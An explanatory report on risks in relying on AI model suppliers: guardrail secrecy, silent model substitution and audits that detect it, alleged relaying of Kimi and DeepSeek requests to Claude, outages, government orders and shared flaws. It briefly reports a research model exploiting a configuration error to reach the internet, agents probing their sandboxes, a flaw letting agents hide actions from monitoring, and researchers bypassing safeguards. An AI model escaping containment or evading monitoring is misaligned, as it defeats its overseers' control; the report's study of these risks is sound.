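Providers argue that attackers can evade a filter more easily once they know how it works. Fable 5 initially had some hidden safeguards, which apparently affected machine-learning work. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. It had preferred hidden safeguards because it could target them narrowly, with few false positives. Visible ones are easier to evade, so Anthropic expected to block more legitimate requests to compensate.

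Some evidence suggests that secrecy helps. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, relies partly on a check that the attacker doesn't know about. Their attacks succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of MELON's design and still succeeded 76% of the time without it. Attackers can also learn a good deal by trying different inputs and seeing which ones the product refuses. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker will know how a system works, and Nasr and colleagues argue for testing guardrails on the same assumption.

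Keeping guardrails secret mostly hurts customers. An attacker needs only one input that gets past the guardrails and can keep trying until one does. A customer needs to know which kinds of harm the guardrails cover, how often they fail and what happens when they block something, and cannot learn any of this by trying a few inputs.

A provider can publish much of this without revealing the details of its filters. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups to decide which to allow, monitor or block. Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, since the industry has no agreed one, and invites outside researchers to report any they find in Fable 5. These publications cover only Anthropic's own safeguards, so a customer who uses Claude through another company's product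 still has to ask that company about the system prompt, filters and limits on actions it has added.

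## Models that change or are replaced without notice

Even a complete account of a product's guardrails covers only the version tested. The vendor, the model provider or the host can later change the model without changing the product's name or appearance. Some changes are routine maintenance, while others are model substitution, in which a company serves a different model from the one it named to the customer.

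### How a model can change under the same name

In the simplest case, the provider updates the model. A provider may offer one label for a fixed version of a model and another that it reassigns to each new version. A vendor whose product uses the second label gets the new version when the provider reassigns it, without changing its own software.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version also tended to put formatting marks around its code, so a program that ran the output directly could fail even if the code was correct. An update can therefore break a product that relies on the model without making the model worse in general.

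A host may also send some requests to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that it might do this to save money or cope with heavy demand. Safeguards can also redirect requests, as when Anthropic's classifiers pass a Fable 5.1 request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic discloses this, but someone using Claude inside another company's product might never hear of it.

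Compression, also called quantisation, changes a model's weights. The host stores each weight less precisely, which reduces memory use and running costs but slightly alters the model's answers. Cai and colleagues found that compressing Meta's Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more on a mathematics test, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%. These tests did not measure security, but the researchers warn that compression might also affect a model's safety.

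A product can also change while the model's weights stay the same. The vendor can rewrite the system prompt, and either the vendor or the model's developer can adjust its filters, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable's rules on hacking.

Sometimes the change is unintentional. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations had not caught the decline that users were reporting.

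Any of these changes can make an earlier security test invalid. Suppose a customer makes 1,000 injection attempts against an assistant in March and none succeeds. In April the host starts sending 10% of requests to a weaker model, against which 5% of such attempts succeed. An attacker now succeeds about once in 200 attempts, but the customer still has a report of no successes in 1,000. A new model could also be safer than the old one, but without notice the customer does not know that it needs to test again in either case.

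### Requests for Kimi and DeepSeek that went to Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic accused two Chinese model providers of secretly serving Claude in place of their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude from China, and most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

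DeepSeek allegedly did the same more selectively, checking incoming requests for signs that the user was using certain coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relaying some of those users' requests to Opus. Anthropic says both companies wanted Claude's answers and reasoning to train their own models. It says Xiaomi, by contrast, fed saved conversations between users and Xiaomi's own model into Claude but did not show those users Claude's answers.

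Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. These totals cover all the exchanges that Anthropic linked to the copying of Claude's abilities, although *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) treats them as users' inputs. Anthropic does not say how many requests DeepSeek relayed.

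Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Later that month, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, from unnamed sources, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Other outlets repeated its account. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *涉將敏感數據傳至Claude 美媒：陸調查DeepSeek、月之暗面* says officials visited both companies to question executives and staff but had not decided on any penalty. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said she did not know the details of the allegations and objected to smears against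 China. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* adds that Beijing feared a leak of military, police and company information to the United States, which might breach Chinese data security law.

Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind its claims. The reported inquiry suggests that the Chinese regulator takes the allegations seriously, but it does not confirm them.

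If the allegations are true, the relays also breached customers' confidentiality by passing their requests to Anthropic, which has described some of them. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a tracked person was behaving abnormally. Another revealed internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies. A DeepSeek user exposed login details for a Russian government database.

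Anthropic says Moonshot reached Claude through a proxy service, and that the operators of such services often save conversations without users' knowledge. A customer's data could therefore have reached two companies with which the customer had no contract. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told reporters that the same conduct by an American provider would be "a large privacy scandal".

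A vendor can avoid this risk by running Kimi's open weights itself or using another host, as Cursor did with Fireworks AI. If it uses another host, it has to trust that host to serve the right model.

### How a statistical audit works

An auditor who can't see inside a service can still compare its answers with those of the model its provider claims to use.

1. The auditor obtains a trusted reference, which is a genuine copy of the named model. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but for a closed model it has to use the provider's official service.
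2. It chooses prompts that look like ordinary use. A dishonest service that recognised a test could send the test prompts to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.
3. It collects answers from the service, compares them with the reference and expresses the difference as a number.
4. It sets a threshold for raising the alarm. Honest services also differ from the reference, because of randomness, settings and hardware, so the threshold has to allow for this. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest services that the test wrongly flags, and auditors often aim for 5%.
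5. It tries the test on known substitutions to estimate the detection power, which is the share of dishonest services that the test flags. A test that never raised the alarm would have no false alarms, but it would have no power either.

A single answer reveals very little when a service swaps only some of its requests. Suppose the named model gives a certain kind of odd answer 1% of the time and the substitute does so 30% of the time. If the service sends 10% of requests to the substitute, the overall share of odd answers is:

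0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

This service gives an ordinary answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 99% for an honest service, so a single ordinary answer barely helps to tell them apart. Over 200 independent requests, the honest service should give about two odd answers and the dishonest one about eight. An auditor who flags a service for six or more odd answers would wrongly flag the honest service 1.6% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 80% of the time.

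### What the published tests can detect

Cai and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the methods available in early 2025 for detecting a substituted model and found none that worked reliably against a determined provider. Asking a model its name fails if the provider uses a system prompt to make it give a different one. Earlier researchers had reported that classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but these classifiers did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed copy. Checking for identical answers also failed, because even with random choice switched off, none of the answers that commercial services gave to 100 prompts exactly matched those from a local copy.

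The researchers also tested a statistical method called maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how often two sets of answers have the same token in the same position. When 20% of a service's answers came from a compressed copy of a large model, the test flagged the service about as rarely as it would flag one that used only the full model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running the model it names. The method takes one answer per prompt from the service and many from a local copy of the named model. It scores every answer by how likely each token was under the local model, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones. If the service's answer scores above 37 of 100 local answers, for example, its rank is 0.37. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if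 the two models are the same but tend to bunch if they differ, which a standard statistical test can detect.

The method outperformed maximum mean discrepancy in experiments with compressed, retrained and completely different models. It needs only ordinary prompts, so the service can't easily recognise an audit. But it works only for open-weight models, and the experiments assumed that the auditor used the same settings as the service.

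*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that also works for closed models, because its reference is the provider's official service. The audit asks for numerical answers about moderately obscure facts, since many models know the common ones and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between attempts. It uses questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes the same wrong answer, while other models often answer differently. It stores these answers as the model's fingerprint.

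The auditor then asks the suspect service the questions and counts how many answers differ from the stored ones. A genuine model also sometimes gives answers that differ from its own fingerprint, so the researchers measure how often this happens and take a cautious upper estimate. They flag the service if a genuine model with that error rate would give at least as many differing answers less than 5% of the time.

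In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model or in 28 later trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 7%. In all 155 substitutions, the substitute was cheaper than the named model or in the same price range, because the researchers assumed that a dishonest reseller wants to save money. Moonshot allegedly relayed requests to a much more expensive model. The method detected most substitutions of that kind, but not all.

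In all 155 cases, the service answered every request with a substitute model. In simulations of partial swapping, the test detected 95% of cases once a cheap substitute answered 15% to 34% of requests, or once a substitute of similar quality answered 22% to 55%.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to detect smaller shares. They work for a company called TokenRhythm Technologies. A local copy of the named model calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the service:

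z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest hosts choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers with unusually high scores. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more of them than an honest host's settings would produce.

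The researchers tried this on 26 honest services that ran two open-weight models, and none triggered an alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. They then simulated services that swapped the model for 10% of requests, with 200 requests per audit. The audits caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings all involved the previous release of the same model, and detection rates there were 42%, 33% and zero, so a host that quietly kept running an older release might well escape detection.

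| Test | Reference the auditor needs | Works for closed models | Detection when a service swaps some requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy, tested by Cai and colleagues | Sample answers from a trusted copy | Yes, with a trusted official service | About chance at 20% swapped, for a compressed copy |
| Rank-based uniformity, Zhu and colleagues | A local copy with matching settings | No | 0% at 10% swapped, in a later test by Mei and colleagues |
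| Knowledge boundary, Fang and colleagues | The provider's official service | Yes | 95% at between 15% and 55% swapped, depending on the substitute |
| API-TAIL, Mei and colleagues | The weights and a machine to run them | No | 0% to 100% at 10% swapped, with a median of 99% |

The figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers used different models, substitutes and numbers of requests. Mei and colleagues adapted the uniformity test themselves and set its threshold to allow for a wide range of honest settings, which makes any test less sensitive. Each team also designed the trials in which its own method did best.

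### What audits of resellers found

Resellers of model access can increase their profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study cited by Fang and colleagues, reported deceptive claims about models by unofficial resellers.

They also audited 28 services on six reseller platforms, which they did not name. Seven services gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. Six of the seven were advertised as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models tested. One platform's answers differed from the reference on 47.9% of the Opus questions and 43.8% of the Sonnet questions. The genuine models had differed from their own stored answers on only 4.3% and 1.3% of questions, respectively.

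Other cases were less clear, and two of the seven flags were close to the threshold. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of honest services, 28 of them would produce one or two false alarms. Seven flags therefore suggest that some of the differences are real, but not necessarily all.

Seven platforms sold both Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, at a lower and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. For Sonnet, it flagged the cheaper version on two and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is consistent with platforms substituting models to save money, but Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take further evidence. The platforms are not a random sample of the market, so the results do not show how often established cloud hosts or software vendors replace models.

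### Why users of built-in assistants can rarely run these audits

All these tests assume that the auditor can send prompts directly to a model, without the text that a built-in assistant adds. In Mei and colleagues' study, one service that openly added its own system prompt triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A vendor's product could also trigger the alarm even if the vendor used exactly the model it claimed.

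The knowledge-boundary test is less affected by such additions. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials that varied the system prompt, temperature and retrieved text. But the fingerprints in the main test contained between 105 and 681 questions. An assistant that looked up the answers on the web, or refused questions unrelated to work, would probably make the comparison unreliable.

The customer also needs a trusted reference to compare against. For a closed model, the customer has to pay for the provider's official service and assume that it is honest. This assumption fails if the provider makes the substitution, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi has open weights, so an auditor could use a local copy instead. DeepSeek's alleged relay would be harder to catch, because an auditor who did not use one of the selected coding tools would have received answers from the genuine model.

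To check which model a product uses, a customer needs a named model to compare its answers with. Many vendors do not say which model or version a feature uses, and some products legitimately send different parts of a task to different models. Even without this information, the customer can repeat its own security tests from time to time. A clear change in the results suggests that something in the product has changed, but does not show whether it was the model, the system prompt or a filter.

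A provider could offer stronger proof by running models in a trusted execution environment, as Cai and colleagues suggest. This is a protected part of a processor that can show an outsider which software and weights it is using. With 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the amount of text their test system produced by less than 3%. However, the provider has to choose to offer such proof, and the vendor would have to pass it on to the customer.

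## Dependence on a few model suppliers

A product usually keeps working when a provider or host swaps its model, but if the provider withdraws the model or the host's machines fail, every product that depends on that model or host can lose the same functions at once. Customers can then do little but wait, unless the vendor has another model ready.

### How concentrated the supply is

There appears to be no public count of how many commercial products use each model, so the available figures measure other things, such as countries' shares of computing power and leading models. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review reports several of them secondhand. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop the most advanced models and, by one count, all 50 of the top-ranked models. Stanford's AI Index counts 59 notable models from American organisations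 in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country.

Counting model suppliers by country hides competition between companies, since a vendor unhappy with one American provider can switch to another. But a government can restrict every provider in its territory, and then the country matters more than the number of companies.

Many national projects meant to escape dependence on a few model suppliers build on those suppliers' models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. Qwen is also the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

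Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large routing service, in mid-2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* reports that the five most popular models there over a month were all Chinese. These figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of built-in assistants, because heavy use of a cheap model counts for more than light use of an expensive one. They also exclude vendors that buy directly from a provider, as Microsoft does.

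A few companies also dominate hosting. Software vendors buy Claude mainly from Anthropic itself or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's cloud also runs OpenAI's models, so a vendor with contracts for both Claude and GPT may still depend on one company's data centres.

### Outages and shortages

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Cloudflare traced the fault to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection software. The file exceeded the software's limit, and the software failed across Cloudflare's network. Most traffic resumed after about three hours, and the company reported normal service after nearly six.

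Two competing providers relied on the same third company to connect their websites to users, so someone who paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both, even though the models had not failed. Products that reached the models by another route may have been unaffected.

A provider can also run short of computing power without a technical failure. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand nearly used up the company's capacity, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. A vendor seeking a replacement supplier that week might have been turned away. The same could happen after a failure at a large provider, because many of its customers would turn to the same few alternatives within hours.

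### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

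Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but the government never published its own reasoning.

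A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. Customers who bought Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

Before Fable became available again, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding. A vendor that had tested its product on Fable in the second week of June therefore had to test it again in July.

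The suspension probably did limited damage, because Anthropic's other models kept working and Fable had been on sale for only three days. Vendors would find it much harder to cope with an order against a model they had relied on for a year. Such an order might also affect more than one provider. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A vendor that used OpenAI as its backup supplier would not have been fully protected from government action.

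### The federal ban on Anthropic

The earlier dispute concerned the company rather than a particular model. According to MeriTalk, an American news service that covers government technology, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, although the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that he gave some agencies, including the Defense Department, six months to phase it out.

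The government also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. A software vendor with one defence contract and a commercial product built on Claude would have had to give up one or the other.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's directive and the designation made under one statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Mondaq, a legal publisher, reported in April that the Defense Department's separate designation under a second statute remained in effect. A federal appeals court in Washington later declined to suspend the restrictions challenged in the second lawsuit.

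The injunction also could not restore Anthropic's position as a supplier. *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*, an analysis by the American law firm Taft, points out that it stopped the government from enforcing the ban but did not require any agency to use Anthropic's products. The California court's later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

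The National Law Review article argues that such restrictions arrive quickly and that reversing them takes a lawsuit. The ban on Anthropic fits that description, but the government lifted the June order in less than three weeks without a court ruling. The article is more convincing when it argues that restrictions can arrive without warning. For example, a 2025 rule requiring export licences for the weights of advanced closed models is still in the federal regulations. The government has only said that it will not enforce the rule, and the article says the government could start enforcing it without notice.

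### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

A supplier can also end a contract because it distrusts the customer's new owner. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November, and would provide no new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said that its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI also accused Elon Musk's companies of having broken earlier agreements.

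OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He also put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at only about 5%. Cursor already offered Claude and its own models, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The product would have survived, although the 5% average doesn't show how much the loss would affect a team that had built all its work around GPT.

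Customers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paid OpenAI directly, but some features would not have worked. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists autocomplete, background agents and the command-line tool among them.

The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI temporarily extended access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had earlier refused to supply. The deal strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

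The move turned out to be unnecessary for customers who had taken their work elsewhere in the autumn, but they could not have known that in September. If they had waited and the talks had failed, they would have had little time to switch.

### Safety pauses and retirements

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October. The restart covered training and the company's internal use of its frontier models, not the released models that customers were already using. A pause like this mainly threatens vendors that have planned products around a model that doesn't exist yet. A provider that found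 a serious danger in a released model might have to withdraw it, which would affect customers much as the June order did.

Retirements are more predictable. Providers stop running old models to free machines for new ones, and they publish the dates. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its developer service on 11 December. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a vendor that adopted it at release would have had 16 months of use. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's notices, explains that later requests for these models will return an error. The vendor also loses any versions it has trained further, which stop working on the same day.

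According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google would instead automatically redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. This keeps products running, but a vendor that missed the notice will be using a model it has never tested. OpenAI's error is more disruptive but harder to overlook.

The replacement may cost more. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million tokens of input and $2 per million tokens of output, while the successor OpenAI suggests costs $1 and $5. The successor may also reject a setting that the old model accepted, so changing the model's name in the code is not always enough. Retirement dates can also depend on the host, since Amazon and Google set their own for the Claude models they run.

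### What a second model adds

Availability is the share of time that a service works. Suppose a vendor's own software is available 99.9% of the time and needs a model that is available 99.5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, the product works only when both do:

0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994, or 99.4%

Now suppose the vendor adds a second model, also available 99.5% of the time, and switches to it whenever the first one fails. If the two models fail independently, both are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time. The availability of the product becomes:

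0.999 × (1 − 0.000025) = 0.99898, or about 99.9%

The second model has removed nearly all the downtime that the first one caused. But suppose both models run on the same cloud, which is itself available 99.7% of the time and so accounts for about three-fifths of each model's downtime. When the cloud fails, both models fail, and no number of extra models on that cloud can raise the product's availability above:

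0.999 × 0.997 = 0.996, or 99.6%

The table gives the expected downtime in a 30-day month, with two further variations.

| Arrangement | Availability of the product | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One model at 99.5% | 99.40% | 4 hours 19 minutes |
| Two models at 99.5% on the same cloud | 99.60% | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Two independent models at 99.5% | 99.90% | 44 minutes |
| The same, but switching fails one time in ten | 99.85% | 1 hour 6 minutes |
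| One model at 99.5% and an independent one at 95% | 99.88% | 54 minutes |

In this example, the shared cloud removes about 60% of the benefit of a second model. The last row is more encouraging for small vendors, because a reserve model that is down one hour in twenty but fails independently of the first model is still far more useful than a very reliable one on the same cloud as the first.

These calculations work for technical faults, which are frequent enough to average, but they are a poor guide to outages caused by government orders or contract disputes. A model that is unavailable for 19 days has an availability of 94.8% for the year, even if it never fails on any other day. Its downtime is about ten times that of a service with 99.5% availability.

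### Several suppliers, or a model of one's own

A vendor that keeps a second provider's model as a backup has to test it with the product's own system prompt, tools and filters, and repeat the tests whenever either provider changes something. Otherwise, the vendor won't know whether the backup can do the job until there is an outage.

The second model will also have different guardrails. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, the chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts ranged from about 2% to 94%, depending on the model. A product that switches automatically is only as resistant as the model in use at the time, and an attacker could wait for an outage or try to cause one. The vendor can reduce this risk by giving the assistant fewer permissions while the second model is in use, for instance by letting it summarise mail but not send it.

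Each extra provider may also hold customers' data under its own terms. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, which it says it needs to investigate jailbreaks. A customer that chose a product because its original model provider deleted data immediately could reasonably object if the vendor added Fable 5 as a backup.

A vendor can avoid some of these difficulties by running an open-weight model on its own machines. No supplier can then retire the model or cut off access to it, and prompts need not leave the vendor's systems. However, the vendor has to provide the computers, security updates and any filters itself. If it instead rents computers from the cloud provider that runs its main model, both models depend on that provider.

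Open-weight models used to be too weak to serve as a reserve, but the gap has narrowed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A model that far behind should be adequate for summarising email, though perhaps not for the hardest coding tasks.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a vendor that uses them to avoid dependence on Washington can face other legal risks. According to the National Law Review article, a business subject to American export controls can risk a violation through the way it interacts with a Chinese model. A contractor would also have to remove such a model if Congress adopted the House committees' proposed ban. A vendor could instead choose France's Mistral, which the article describes as the only provider outside the United States and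 China that observers consistently place near the frontier.

For most customers, the software vendor chooses the model supplier. A customer can still decide which tasks must continue without the assistant and make sure staff know how to do them.

### Financial stability and the case for large suppliers

Financial authorities have raised the same concern about banks and insurers. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national authorities, listed reliance on a few outside suppliers among the AI-related weaknesses that could increase risk across the financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a disruption at one provider could have system-wide effects, especially if firms could not switch quickly to another.

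The main argument for accepting some concentration is that large suppliers can afford better security. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web programs use. Few vendors running their own open-weight model could pay for such an exercise, and if a hundred of them each handled their own security, most would probably have weaker protection.

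Large suppliers are still not secure, despite their resources. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Attackers also have more to gain from targeting a large supplier, and a flaw that gets past its defences can affect many products at once.

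The argument also applies only to failures that better security can prevent. Anthropic's spending on safeguards did not prevent the June order, and OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX began with a change in Cursor's ownership. So a vendor could reasonably use a large provider for everyday work and keep a modest, separately hosted model for when that provider is unavailable.

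## How one flaw can spread across many products

When a shared supplier stops working, its customers notice within minutes. A shared security flaw can go unnoticed for months, and an attacker who finds it can use it against many products before anyone repairs it. There are three main routes by which this can happen:

- Several products call the same model, so an attack that works on the model in one product may also work in the others. Products built on the same open-weight base model can share flaws in a similar way, including any backdoor in the base.
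- An attack developed on one model also works on a different one. This is called transfer, and it can affect products whose vendors have no supplier in common.
- Several products share a part other than the model. It might be a gateway library that passes requests to different models, a connector to a sales database, an access token that lets software log in without a password, or a repository from which vendors download models.

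A vendor that switches to another company's model avoids a flaw in the old model but is still vulnerable to an attack that works on both models. Switching also does nothing about a stolen access token.

### Estimating the spread

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far a flaw might reach:

products affected = products in use × share using the flawed part × share exposed to attacker text × chance the attack works there

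Each share applies only to the products left after the previous step. Suppose 10,000 products are in use and 30% of them call a certain model. Outsiders can get text into 60% of those, for instance by sending an email, and the attack works in 10% of the exposed products. The number affected is then:

10,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 180

The table adds an example for each of the other two routes. All the numbers are invented.

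| Route | Share using the flawed part | Share exposed | Chance the attack works | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 180 |
| Transfer to products on other models | 70% | 60% | 2% | 84 |
| Tampered gateway library | 20% | 5% | 90% | 90 |

A tampered library can do damage even if no attacker text reaches a model, so "exposed" in the last row means the vendor installed the tampered version. In the transfer row, the attack works only a fifth as often as on the original model, but it still affects 84 more products because so many use other models.

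Nobody outside the industry can fill in the real numbers, because vendors seldom disclose which model they use and published attack success rates mostly come from test environments. The formula also counts products rather than victims, and one product may have a million users. It is most useful for showing what a vendor can change. For example, halving the share of products that read text from strangers halves the number of products affected, even if the model is no safer.

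### The same average with a different worst case

The estimate gives an average, which can hide the risk of many products failing at once. Suppose 100 products each have a 5% chance of a serious security failure in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them fail is:

C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k)

If 100 products each have an independent 5% chance of failing, an average of five will fail, and the chance that at least 20 fail is about one in ten million. If all 100 products instead share one flaw that has a 5% chance of causing a failure, they either all fail or all survive. The average is still five failures, but the chance of 20 or more is now 5%.

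| Arrangement | Average failures | Chance of none | Chance of 20 or more | Chance of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent products | 5 | 0.6% | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| Four groups of 25, each with its own shared flaw | 5 | 81.5% | 18.5% | 1 in 160,000 |
| All 100 share one flaw | 5 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Dividing the products among four suppliers almost removes the chance that all of them fail. But it makes a failure of at least 20 products more likely than with a single supplier, because any of the four groups can cause one. Whether a few suppliers are better than one therefore depends on how large a failure customers and emergency responders could handle.

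A customer with only one of these products faces the same 5% risk in every row. The difference between rows matters to customers that use several products or keep one as a backup for another, and to the specialists who investigate breaches, since they could receive all the calls in the same week.

### Monoculture

Monoculture is the reliance of many products on the same model or component. The term comes from farming, where planting one crop over a large area means a single disease can destroy it all. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) note that computer security researchers have long used this comparison, and ask whether monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

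In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name from the same list, with the same mistakes in it. If the second firm ranks the candidates itself, its choice draws on new information.

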